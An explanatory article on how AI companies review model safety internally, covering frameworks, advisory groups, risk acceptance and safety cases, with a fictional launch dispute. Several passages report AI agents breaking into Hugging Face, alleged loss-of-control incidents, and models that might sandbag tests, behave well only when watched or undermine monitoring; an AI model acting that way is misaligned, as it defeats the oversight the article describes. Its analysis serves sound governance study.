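# Internal safety review of AI systems: how companies decide when their own teams disagree

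## Who reviews the safety of an AI system inside a company?

Internal safety review is a company's own examination of whether an AI system is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. Developers of the largest AI models carry out such reviews, as do hospitals and banks that use much simpler algorithms. Staff test the system and write up the results, a group of reviewers studies them, and someone with authority decides whether the work goes ahead.

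Safety review can start long before a model's public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sealed-off computing environments called sandboxes. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff or systems use it, before or without any public release. External deployment makes it available to people and organisations outside the company. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

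### An imagined launch

In a fictional example, a company plans to release a new model in three weeks, and its large customers already know the date. An engineer reruns an old hacking test with better software tools attached to the model, and the model breaks into a practice network in two of twenty attempts. Earlier versions never succeeded. But one of the two break-ins went through a misconfigured server, so it may not count.

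The chief executive wants one recommendation, but five groups inside the company give different ones. The researchers want to repair the test and run it again, which will take ten days. The product managers want to keep the launch date, and they point out that a rival already sells a model that is probably just as good at hacking. The safety staff would launch on time but switch off the hacking help for everyone except vetted customers. The security team says that if the result is real, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) need better protection from theft tonight, whatever happens to the launch. The lawyers ask whether the company's published rules now require it to act, and how to describe the test in the system card, the public report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that usually comes out at launch.

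A company's main tool for settling who reviews safety is its safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access or tightening security. Some developers also want their staff to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls it "an aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard.

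If the company accepts the safety staff's proposal, it gives a conditional approval, which lets the project proceed only within stated limits or once stated measures are in place. If the reviewers recommend waiting and the chief executive launches anyway, that is an override. If the product team never shows the new result to the reviewers whom the rules require it to consult, that is a bypass. The company's framework may allow an override, and the reviewers' advice stays on file, whereas a bypass breaks the rules and may leave no record. Outsiders often confuse the two.

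### Four kinds of reviewer

A review board is a standing group inside a company that examines AI systems and advises on or approves them. The most common kind looks at products and at "responsible AI" broadly, including privacy, bias, legal compliance and ordinary malfunction. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science, and eight of them described such a board where they worked. Members included privacy officers, clinicians, biostatisticians and model-risk specialists. Some boards read only the documentation, while others, mostly in finance and health care, examined every model. Several interviewees wanted the board involved from the planning stage, but one health-care board looked at a system only when its developers asked.

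Five of the eight boards could stop a project. The boards at the only technology company and the only government body had no decision power. Approval times also varied. One financial firm approved a low-risk model almost instantly and a complex one in two weeks to a month, while a health-care tool connected to patient records could take more than a year. In the imagined company, a board of this kind probably signed off weeks ago, based on paperwork written before the new hacking test.

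Severe risks often go to a separate group. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) describes as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigations and makes recommendations to leadership. It considers only risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. After the standard tests and before deployment, the group reads a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the measures meant to prevent harm. It decides some questions itself, such as whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, but it only advises on the release. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". These details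 come from the April 2025 version of the framework, which OpenAI has since begun to rewrite, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Lawyers and compliance officers check a launch against the law and the company's own published promises. They see incident reports and draft disclosures as well as test results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European rules, has the legal function oversee changes to the document and provides for continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether the people who manage risk follow it. The framework gives the lawyers no vote of their own on a release, though a general counsel who writes that a launch would break the law is presumably hard to ignore. At G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, the general counsel sits on the same governance board as the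 heads of responsible AI and technology risk, so the board includes two of these four kinds of reviewer.

The board of directors' committee is the only reviewer with authority over the chief executive. OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and later made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. When it announced the change, OpenAI said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee therefore sees mainly what executives bring to it, and usually late, though it can demand further reports. The *Preparedness Framework* allows the board to reverse a decision or order a different course. It is less clear how often the committee is involved. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and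 overseen by the committee, but this wording doesn't specify which ones are. In the imagined company, the directors will hear about the two break-ins if an executive thinks they are worth mentioning.

### Three decisions that people confuse

Much of the disagreement over the late test arises because people are answering different questions. The researchers' ten-day rerun would help establish whether the model has reached a capability threshold. The safety staff's proposal for a restricted launch concerns whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive must decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company applies its safeguards.

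The threshold decision concerns the model's abilities. For hacking, OpenAI's "High" threshold covers, among other things, a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Staff decide in advance which test scores will count as a warning, but OpenAI also allows for "holistic judgment", including about whether the test was any good. It treats a one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Some tests can rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't prove that it has. In such cases, OpenAI's cautious practice has been to treat models as having reached the threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A company that followed this practice would start on stronger safeguards without waiting for the rerun.

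OpenAI had said that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the one above High. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, reported that after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, the company now believed Astra met that threshold. A model at this level can, given suitable tools and access, discover new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without a human directing each step. The finding meant that a release required stronger safeguards, but it did not by itself determine whether Astra would be released.

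Whether safeguards are adequate depends as much on how a model is deployed as on the model itself. Abilities that are acceptable when only fifty vetted security firms can use them may be too dangerous in a free app. OpenAI's Safeguards Report is supposed to list how severe harm could occur, match each possibility to specific protections, give evidence of how well those protections work, and estimate the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest other conditions.

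The product managers' claim that the rival's model is "probably just as good at hacking" would not be enough under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm this rigorously. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

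Risk acceptance is the decision, by a named person or body, to proceed despite the residual risk. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes this decision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes other companies' policies as they stood in December 2025. At Meta, a leadership team approves the release. At Cohere, which sells models to businesses, the chief executive has delegated the final decision to the chief scientist. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee decides.

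In practice, these roles overlap. When reviewers find that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, they have already judged how much risk is tolerable, which is supposed to be the executive's job. The *Frontier Governance Framework* even discusses capability thresholds under the heading of risk acceptance. The overlap can also help an executive who wants to launch. They could openly accept the risk and sign for it, or they could question whether that second break-in really counted, which looks like a technical remark and leaves nobody on record as accepting the risk.

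### From ethics principles to safety frameworks

Companies first reviewed AI for ethical problems rather than dangerous capabilities. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published AI principles and began reviewing projects against them. Microsoft by then had a committee, Aether, that advised its leadership on AI ethics. Reviewers in this period asked whether a project fitted the company's stated values, and no test score automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Some of the new bodies were short-lived. Google announced an outside advisory council in 2019 and closed it about a week later, after an outcry over its membership. Hadley and colleagues note that large technology companies have announced responsible-AI teams with much publicity and later dismantled them.

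The first company to pilot a safety framework did so in September 2023. That December, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which created the Safety Advisory Group. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development. The older product and ethics boards remained, and a large company may now run both kinds of review on one launch.

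### How far the evidence goes

Most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from people with a stake in how the reviews are perceived. Published procedures are the easiest source to find and quote. They are good evidence of what a company has promised and who holds formal power, but weak evidence of what happened before a particular launch. A company's own account of a decision or an accident adds facts that nobody else has, but the company chooses which ones to disclose.

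Independent investigators can correct for that only as far as their access allows. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for longer work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can withhold information from one of them, Apollo Research, and choose which employees Apollo speaks to.

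*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes more mixed terms from Apollo. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that assessors receive some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code and training data.

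Interviews capture daily routines that official documents leave out. Hadley and colleagues contacted 35 people and interviewed 17 in the summer of 2023, before most safety frameworks existed. Only one of the eight boards was at a technology company. Their findings are therefore a poor guide to how the makers of the largest models treat severe risks, though they are useful for understanding how review boards work in general. Nearly all the interviewees struggled to define success for a board.

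Lawsuits can force internal documents into the open, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations, which a court may not uphold. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Press reports come out faster but are harder to check. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. Constantin (2026) covered the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and a day later added the company's response that the team remained. People can describe the same reorganisation as a disbandment or a reshuffle, and an outsider has little means of telling which it was.

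Former employees know the most about a company's safety review and also risk the most by speaking about it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then addressed an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time, and that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI responded in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the letter described, and that the researchers were not dismissed for raising safety concerns. It added that it generally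 keeps employment matters private. Because OpenAI holds the investigation file, the public has to rely on the researchers' detailed account and the company's firm denial.

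## How does a system get from test results to a release decision?

Companies' published procedures describe how test results should lead to a release decision, though practice may differ. Staff first write down how a model could cause a catastrophe, then test whether it has the abilities it would need to do so. They report the scores to reviewers, who make a recommendation, and an executive decides whether to release the model. The company then publishes part of its reasoning and monitors how people use the model. OpenAI roughly follows these steps for each major launch. Anthropic writes its fullest risk report every few months, whether or not a launch is planned.

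### Deciding what to test for

A threat model describes how a particular harm could happen: who would cause it, what they would need, and which step an AI system would make easier. OpenAI keeps threat models for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research, and its Safety Advisory Group approves them. OpenAI keeps a threat model for a danger only if it meets five conditions. Staff must be able to trace a plausible path from the AI to the harm and to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, it must not have been possible in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or irreversible.

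These conditions exclude some abilities that worry people a good deal. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the conditions, and now relies on usage rules and misuse investigations to address it. The Safety Advisory Group would not review a model just because it had become alarmingly good at changing voters' minds. Nuclear weapons are on a secondary research list, partly because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret that OpenAI can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

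The threat model also determines what counts as dangerous. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. If it used last year's models as the baseline, each new model might add only a little help, and a long series of small increases might never reach the threshold.

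### Running the tests

OpenAI tries to test each model at its most dangerous, using the strongest settings, the best available software tools and a version that rarely refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, testers should also try retraining the model, since attackers could do the same. Automated tests come first. If they leave doubt, reviewers can ask for a "deep dive", in which experts might probe the model by hand or an outside laboratory might check whether it helps people with biology experiments.

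Every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that OpenAI plans to release goes through this process. An older model also goes through it if the company changes the terms of its use so much that the earlier reports no longer apply, for example by letting customers retrain it. A small update usually doesn't, unless the model's abilities have jumped unexpectedly, which someone has to notice first.

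Even careful tests often give weak evidence. In the imagined launch, the model broke into the practice network in two of twenty attempts. With so few attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 32%. If the researchers exclude the break-in that went through the misconfigured server, one success remains and the interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The ranges mostly overlap, so the dispute over the server shouldn't change anyone's estimate by much. The dispute could still decide the outcome if the company had set its warning level at two successes.

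### What OpenAI's reviewers receive and recommend

The Capabilities Report gives the Safety Advisory Group the scores, along with anything that should affect how the group interprets them. According to OpenAI, the group can then find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend the matching safeguards, ask for a deep dive, or find that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI describes the last option for cases where the automated scores stayed below their warning levels. It describes no equally simple option for when a score exceeds its warning level, though the group may still conclude that the test was unsound.

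The Safeguards Report takes more work, because staff must choose how to measure each safeguard and set a pass mark for it. Suppose the danger is a criminal who uses the model to break into hospitals. The company might claim that the model will refuse, and support this with results from hired attackers and from public bounties for anyone who gets round the refusals. It might instead claim that its monitors will catch the criminal in time, which requires figures on how many attacks the monitors miss and how fast staff respond. Or it might give the hacking tools only to customers it trusts. The safety staff in the imagined launch want this third option, and would have to show, among other things, that a banned customer can't simply open a new account.

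OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible enough for a company that releases models often, but it means that a reviewer who wants a ten-day delay has to explain why a narrower restriction wouldn't be enough.

Whenever the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "baseline risk from other deployments." OpenAI's strict conditions for lowering its safeguards because of a rival don't apply to this comparison, so the product managers' remark about the rival's model could influence the decision without anyone announcing a change of standards.

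### Who decides, and who can reverse the decision

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and also controls who gives the advice. Under Appendix B of the framework, leadership picks the advisory group's members and chair, and the chair settles any question on which the group needs a final answer. This makes the group more a source of expertise than a check on the chief executive. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for very sensitive material.

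The full board, not its Safety and Security Committee, can reverse a decision. A launch doesn't need approval from either, so a reversal depends on a director learning of a problem and persuading other directors to act, possibly after customers have started using the model.

The framework also has a "fast-track" procedure for responding to newly discovered risks, not for speeding up launches. If staff find that a model is more dangerous than they had thought, they can ask the Safety Advisory Group to deal with the report urgently while its chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

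For a major launch, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for deploying the model. For a model beyond the High threshold, it also publishes information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise to protect trade secrets or public safety. It doesn't promise to disclose when the Safety Advisory Group has advised against a launch, so a reader of the system card may not be able to tell whether the company followed the group's advice or overrode it.

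Monitoring continues after release, to catch misuse and to find out whether the safeguards work as well as claimed in the report. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that they don't, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. It does not commit to withdrawing the model in the meantime.

### Reviewing a model before staff use it

Older procedures focused on the public launch. The April 2025 framework covered internal deployment only in some cases. It applied to agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that staff used only inside the company, if the agents were a substantial advance. It also required protection against misalignment (behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions) before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for hacking.

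At the stricter Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, regardless of its release plans. It had committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was preparing another version. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Much of what is known about the stricter procedure comes from later posts and press reports, which are less precise than the framework about who must approve what.

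In a November post, OpenAI described alignment testing as part of internal deployment. These tests examine what a model tends to do when it has a choice, which a test of its hacking ability can't show. They are needed more once employees start using a model, because employees may connect it to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same post, says OpenAI then watches for attempts to get round security restrictions, data leaks, and sensitive information going to unauthorised destinations. It also reports that OpenAI thinks asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training slows releases but gives the company more confidence in going ahead.

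Some of the review now happens even earlier. OpenAI wrote in September that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Each job needs authorisation from a central system every time it requests output from a model, so staff can stop it without relying on the researcher's code.

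Outsiders will check some of these tests. ITPro reports that Transluce, one of the four firms with access to OpenAI, will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations, while METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Alignment tests are unusually easy to get wrong because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Neither firm has a vote on whether staff may use the model.

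### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, covers four kinds of danger. The first is known chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with basic training, and the second is new ones in the hands of well-funded teams. The third is misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, such as a model that could tamper with its successor's training. The fourth is AI that automates research, starting with AI research.

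Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on these dangers every three to six months, covering all the models that are public at the time and some that it uses only internally. A new release comes with a system card, and Anthropic adds a separate risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Otherwise, the company can rely on its earlier work, which spares staff from repeating a long analysis for every release. Whether a model gets a new analysis therefore depends on how the company interprets "significantly".

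Anthropic's specialists draft the Risk Report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and these criticisms go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The two of them decide whether the assessment is good enough and what happens to any plans that depend on it. The company doesn't say what happens if they disagree.

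The officer approves decisions on training and deployment, interprets the policy, checks major contracts against it, proposes changes to it and receives reports of possible violations. Staff can also send these reports to other people, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and any report about the officer must go to a board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions.

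Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, usually hear of a decision only after the executives have made it. But both must approve the report when an argument about what Anthropic calls marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. The argument is that its models add little to the dangers that other companies' systems already create. Anthropic may well need this argument, because it rewrote its policy in February 2026 after concluding that its ability to keep its old commitments depended on what competitors did.

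GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research organisation's commentary on the February version, describes the condition as a decision "partly based on" marginal risk. Under the July text, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors and of its own efforts to warn the public if it relies partly on the marginal risk argument. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if the argument plays a major role. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote could present the same comparison with rivals as background.

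Outside review is compulsory only in some cases. Anthropic must arrange it when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide independently that the missing information is that important. The trust can also ask for an outside review at any time, and it approves the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers can publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details.

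Outside reviews may arrive late, however. After its executives approve the report, Anthropic gives it to the board and trust, sends it to outside reviewers within a week, and asks them for comments within thirty days. It hopes to finish outside reviews before the board and trust finish theirs, and may later require this. Until then, a critical review is more likely to affect the next decision than the one under review.

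Employees see more than the public does. Anthropic shares the complete report with at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have ordinary clearance. Before July, everyone with ordinary clearance was supposed to get the complete version. The company says it needed to restrict some highly sensitive information as it grew, which is plausible, but the change also left fewer people who could notice if a public report was misleading.

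The policy covers internal use of any model that could significantly increase the risks from misalignment or automated research. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic starts using such a model between risk reports, the next report must explain how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review before internal deployment and another in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment.

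### Councils at Google DeepMind and use reviews at Microsoft

Google DeepMind leaves more of the decision to committees. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) and recommends safeguards. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, products and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Under the Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model that reaches certain capability thresholds can go into general release only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. That body might be either council or another group at Google. The framework also extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

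Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review is based on how people will use a system. Staff must report a project if it could affect somebody's legal status or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A simple program that ranks job applicants could therefore need this review, while a more capable model that tidies spreadsheets might not. The Office of Responsible AI, a central policy team, examines each reported project and sets requirements. In February 2025, Microsoft added a separate framework for its most capable models, under which executive officers or their delegates make the final decision.

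METR counts internal and external oversight among the common elements of these policies, but the companies divide the work quite differently.

| Company and procedure | Who writes the report | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board of directors | Some agents, High-level hacking models at large scale, and all Critical models |
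| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | Internal specialists | Internal critics and usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | No stated procedure | Models that significantly increase risks from misalignment or automated research |
| Google DeepMind, framework of September 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | AGI Safety Council, among others | A corporate governance body, which may be one of the councils | Unclear | Large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
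| Microsoft, Sensitive Uses and framework of February 2025 | Product team reports the use; staff test the most capable models | Office of Responsible AI | Executive officers or delegates, for the most capable models | Unclear | Sensitive Uses review depends on the purpose |

Some organizations outside the largest AI developers also separate advising from deciding. In Hadley and colleagues' study, the technology company's board could only advise, much like OpenAI's group. Mixed membership helps whether a board advises or decides, since a privacy officer and a clinician will worry about different things in the same file. On some boards, members read and commented in their own time. This suits busy specialists, but makes it harder for them to pick up on each other's doubts and ask further questions.

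Hadley and colleagues concluded that a board works best when senior leaders support it and it fits into the organisation's existing controls, and that financial pressure is the greatest worry. They could say less about boards' results, because their interviewees found success hard to define. The number of rejected projects is not an adequate measure, because a board that rejects nothing may be useless, or teams may respect it so much that they fix problems before submitting their projects.

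### Where judgement comes in

None of these procedures turns a score into a decision automatically, and none should. Tests can malfunction, and a model can fail one because of a faulty tool or pass because the answers were in its training data. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" lets reviewers correct for such problems, but it also lets someone discount a result they dislike. OpenAI also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk, a standard with no number attached, so two reviewers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is small enough.

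Anthropic now relies even more on argument. It has largely stopped listing in advance the safeguards that future models will need, saying that such lists proved too rigid and that developers should instead make a strong case for safety. Its August report makes such a case through eight main claims about misalignment. The third is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four claims, in each of which it rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four weaker pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent, but they support it much less if they share a flaw, such as a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Reviewers have to judge how much weight to give that possibility, because evaluation scores can't determine this.

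The threshold for automated AI research is probably the hardest to apply. Anthropic treats it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example of doubling, the baseline is a ninefold gain in a year, because computing power triples and better methods triple what a given amount of it can achieve. Doubling the speed would fit two years of that progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

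To know whether this has happened, the company must estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. In July it decided how to treat one awkward case, in which chips become harder to improve, progress without AI's help falls to threefold a year, and AI assistance brings it back up to ninefold. AI would then be responsible for half of the progress, measured in years of ordinary advance, but the overall pace would be the same as before. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, because it would have no particular reason to expect acceleration. This is a coherent reading of a threshold meant to catch runaway growth, but it means that a company could hand over a great deal of its research to AI without crossing it. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

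Companies sometimes ask their own employees what a model can do. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 under the earlier policy, Anthropic's evidence included a small survey of staff, in which no respondent thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. People who work with a model every day may well notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But they are few, they have jobs and often shares at stake, and they may interpret "soon" and "replace" differently. Such a survey is useful alongside other evidence but is a weak basis for a finding by itself.

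Such findings can come at commercially sensitive times. In November 2026 Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article that relays a Financial Times report, said that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy ahead of its stock market flotation. A chief executive taking a company public has an interest in what its risk assessment concludes, and Anthropic's chief executive is also one of the two people who approve the company's assessment.

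## How is a safety case written, challenged and accepted?

A developer that writes a safety case has to put its judgements about a model in writing, so colleagues and outsiders can challenge them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that the developer must argue for an outcome. It has to explain why its test results mean that the system is safe enough for a stated use, not just show that staff ran every recommended test or report good scores. Reviewers assume that the system isn't safe enough until the argument convinces them.

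Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Their use spread after industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to think through everything that could go wrong. A safety case lets the developer choose its methods. That suits AI, where a test can go out of date within months, but it also means the company with the most to gain from a launch picks the evidence.

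### The parts of the argument

In the imagined launch, the safety staff want to release the model on time but let only vetted customers use its hacking help. Their safety case would begin with a top claim, for example that the restricted release creates no unacceptable risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. They would then have to define "unacceptable". In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million per year.

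A safety case applies only within its operating context, which specifies who can use the model, with which tools, and with which safeguards switched on.

Sub-claims support the top claim, and evidence supports each sub-claim. The staff might claim that ordinary users can't get useful hacking help, that vetting keeps criminals out, and that monitors would catch a vetted customer who turned to crime. To support the vetting claim, they could hire people to apply under false names, then report how many got through. They would also list their assumptions, for example that nobody steals the model's weights.

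A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. If a banned customer has already returned under another name, the vetting claim is false. If the hired impostors knew which documents the company checks, their test is poor evidence. If the monitoring team responded quickly in a drill on a Tuesday morning, the evidence may be sound but show little about how quickly it would respond on Christmas night. The writers can answer a defeater with more evidence or narrow the claim. If they do neither, they should leave the defeater in the document, where the person who accepts the risk will see it.

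Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, so that a missing step is easy to spot. Feakins and colleagues found a missing step in an AI example, where no argument connected the evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack.

A safety case covers one system in one setting, while the company's safety framework covers all of its frontier models. Buhl and colleagues say the people writing a safety case must justify the framework as well as check the model against it. For example, if they rely on a hacking score below OpenAI's High threshold, they must explain why models below High are safe enough to release in that setting.

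### The main types of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four categories. The simplest, inability, is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if someone, or the model itself, tried. If the developer can't show this, it can argue that its safeguards are strong enough. Safeguards against human criminals might be refusals, vetting and monitoring, while those against a misaligned model might be sandboxes and a second AI system that watches it.

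A developer can also argue that a model has dangerous abilities but will not use them to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues call this trustworthiness. Their last category, deference to credible AI advisers, is for systems much more powerful than today's. Here the developer accepts an AI system's judgement about what is safe, but would first need a convincing reason to trust that system.

Developers have mostly relied on the argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm, because ordinary capability tests can support it. This argument weakens as models become more capable. OpenAI could no longer safely rely on it for hacking once it had preliminary evidence, in August 2026, that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for that risk. Anthropic had prepared for this situation in 2024 by sketching safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could no longer rule out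 that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately do badly on tests and undermine monitoring.

For such models, developers need the harder arguments. A test of refusals can fail in an obvious way, when an attacker gets a forbidden answer, but a test of whether a model will behave well gives no such clear signal when it goes wrong. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

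### Thirty attempts without a success

Suppose the imagined company adds another hacking test, in which the model must take over a mock hospital network without human help. The model fails all thirty attempts. The safety staff want to use this result to support an inability argument.

Call the true success rate *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of thirty failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

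(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095, or about 10%.

A model that succeeds in more than 10% of its break-in attempts would break in at least once in more than 95% of 30-attempt tests. The 10% figure comes from the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut that divides three by the number of attempts.

The product managers point out that the model failed all thirty attempts, that 10% is a cautious upper limit on its success rate, and that the true rate could easily be zero. The security team replies that a criminal can try again. At a success rate of 10%, fifty attempts would almost certainly (99.5%) include a break-in. Even a 1% rate would be worrying, because it gives a 63% chance of at least one break-in over a hundred attempts. The test can't exclude that rate, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time would still fail all thirty attempts in about 74% of tests.

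Both teams' arithmetic is correct, but they have different attackers in mind. If a hospital notices the first failed break-in and shuts the attacker out, the success rate of a single attempt matters most, and the product managers have a reasonable point. If the attacker can try hundreds of hospitals, the security team is right to worry. Whoever writes the safety case should state how many attempts they assume and why.

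More testing would narrow the range, but the company would need about 300 attempts without a success to bring the upper bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. No realistic number of attempts would establish a limit like one catastrophe in ten million years. That limit is a yearly rate for the whole world rather than a probability per attempt, so the safety case would also need claims about how many people would try and what else they would need to succeed.

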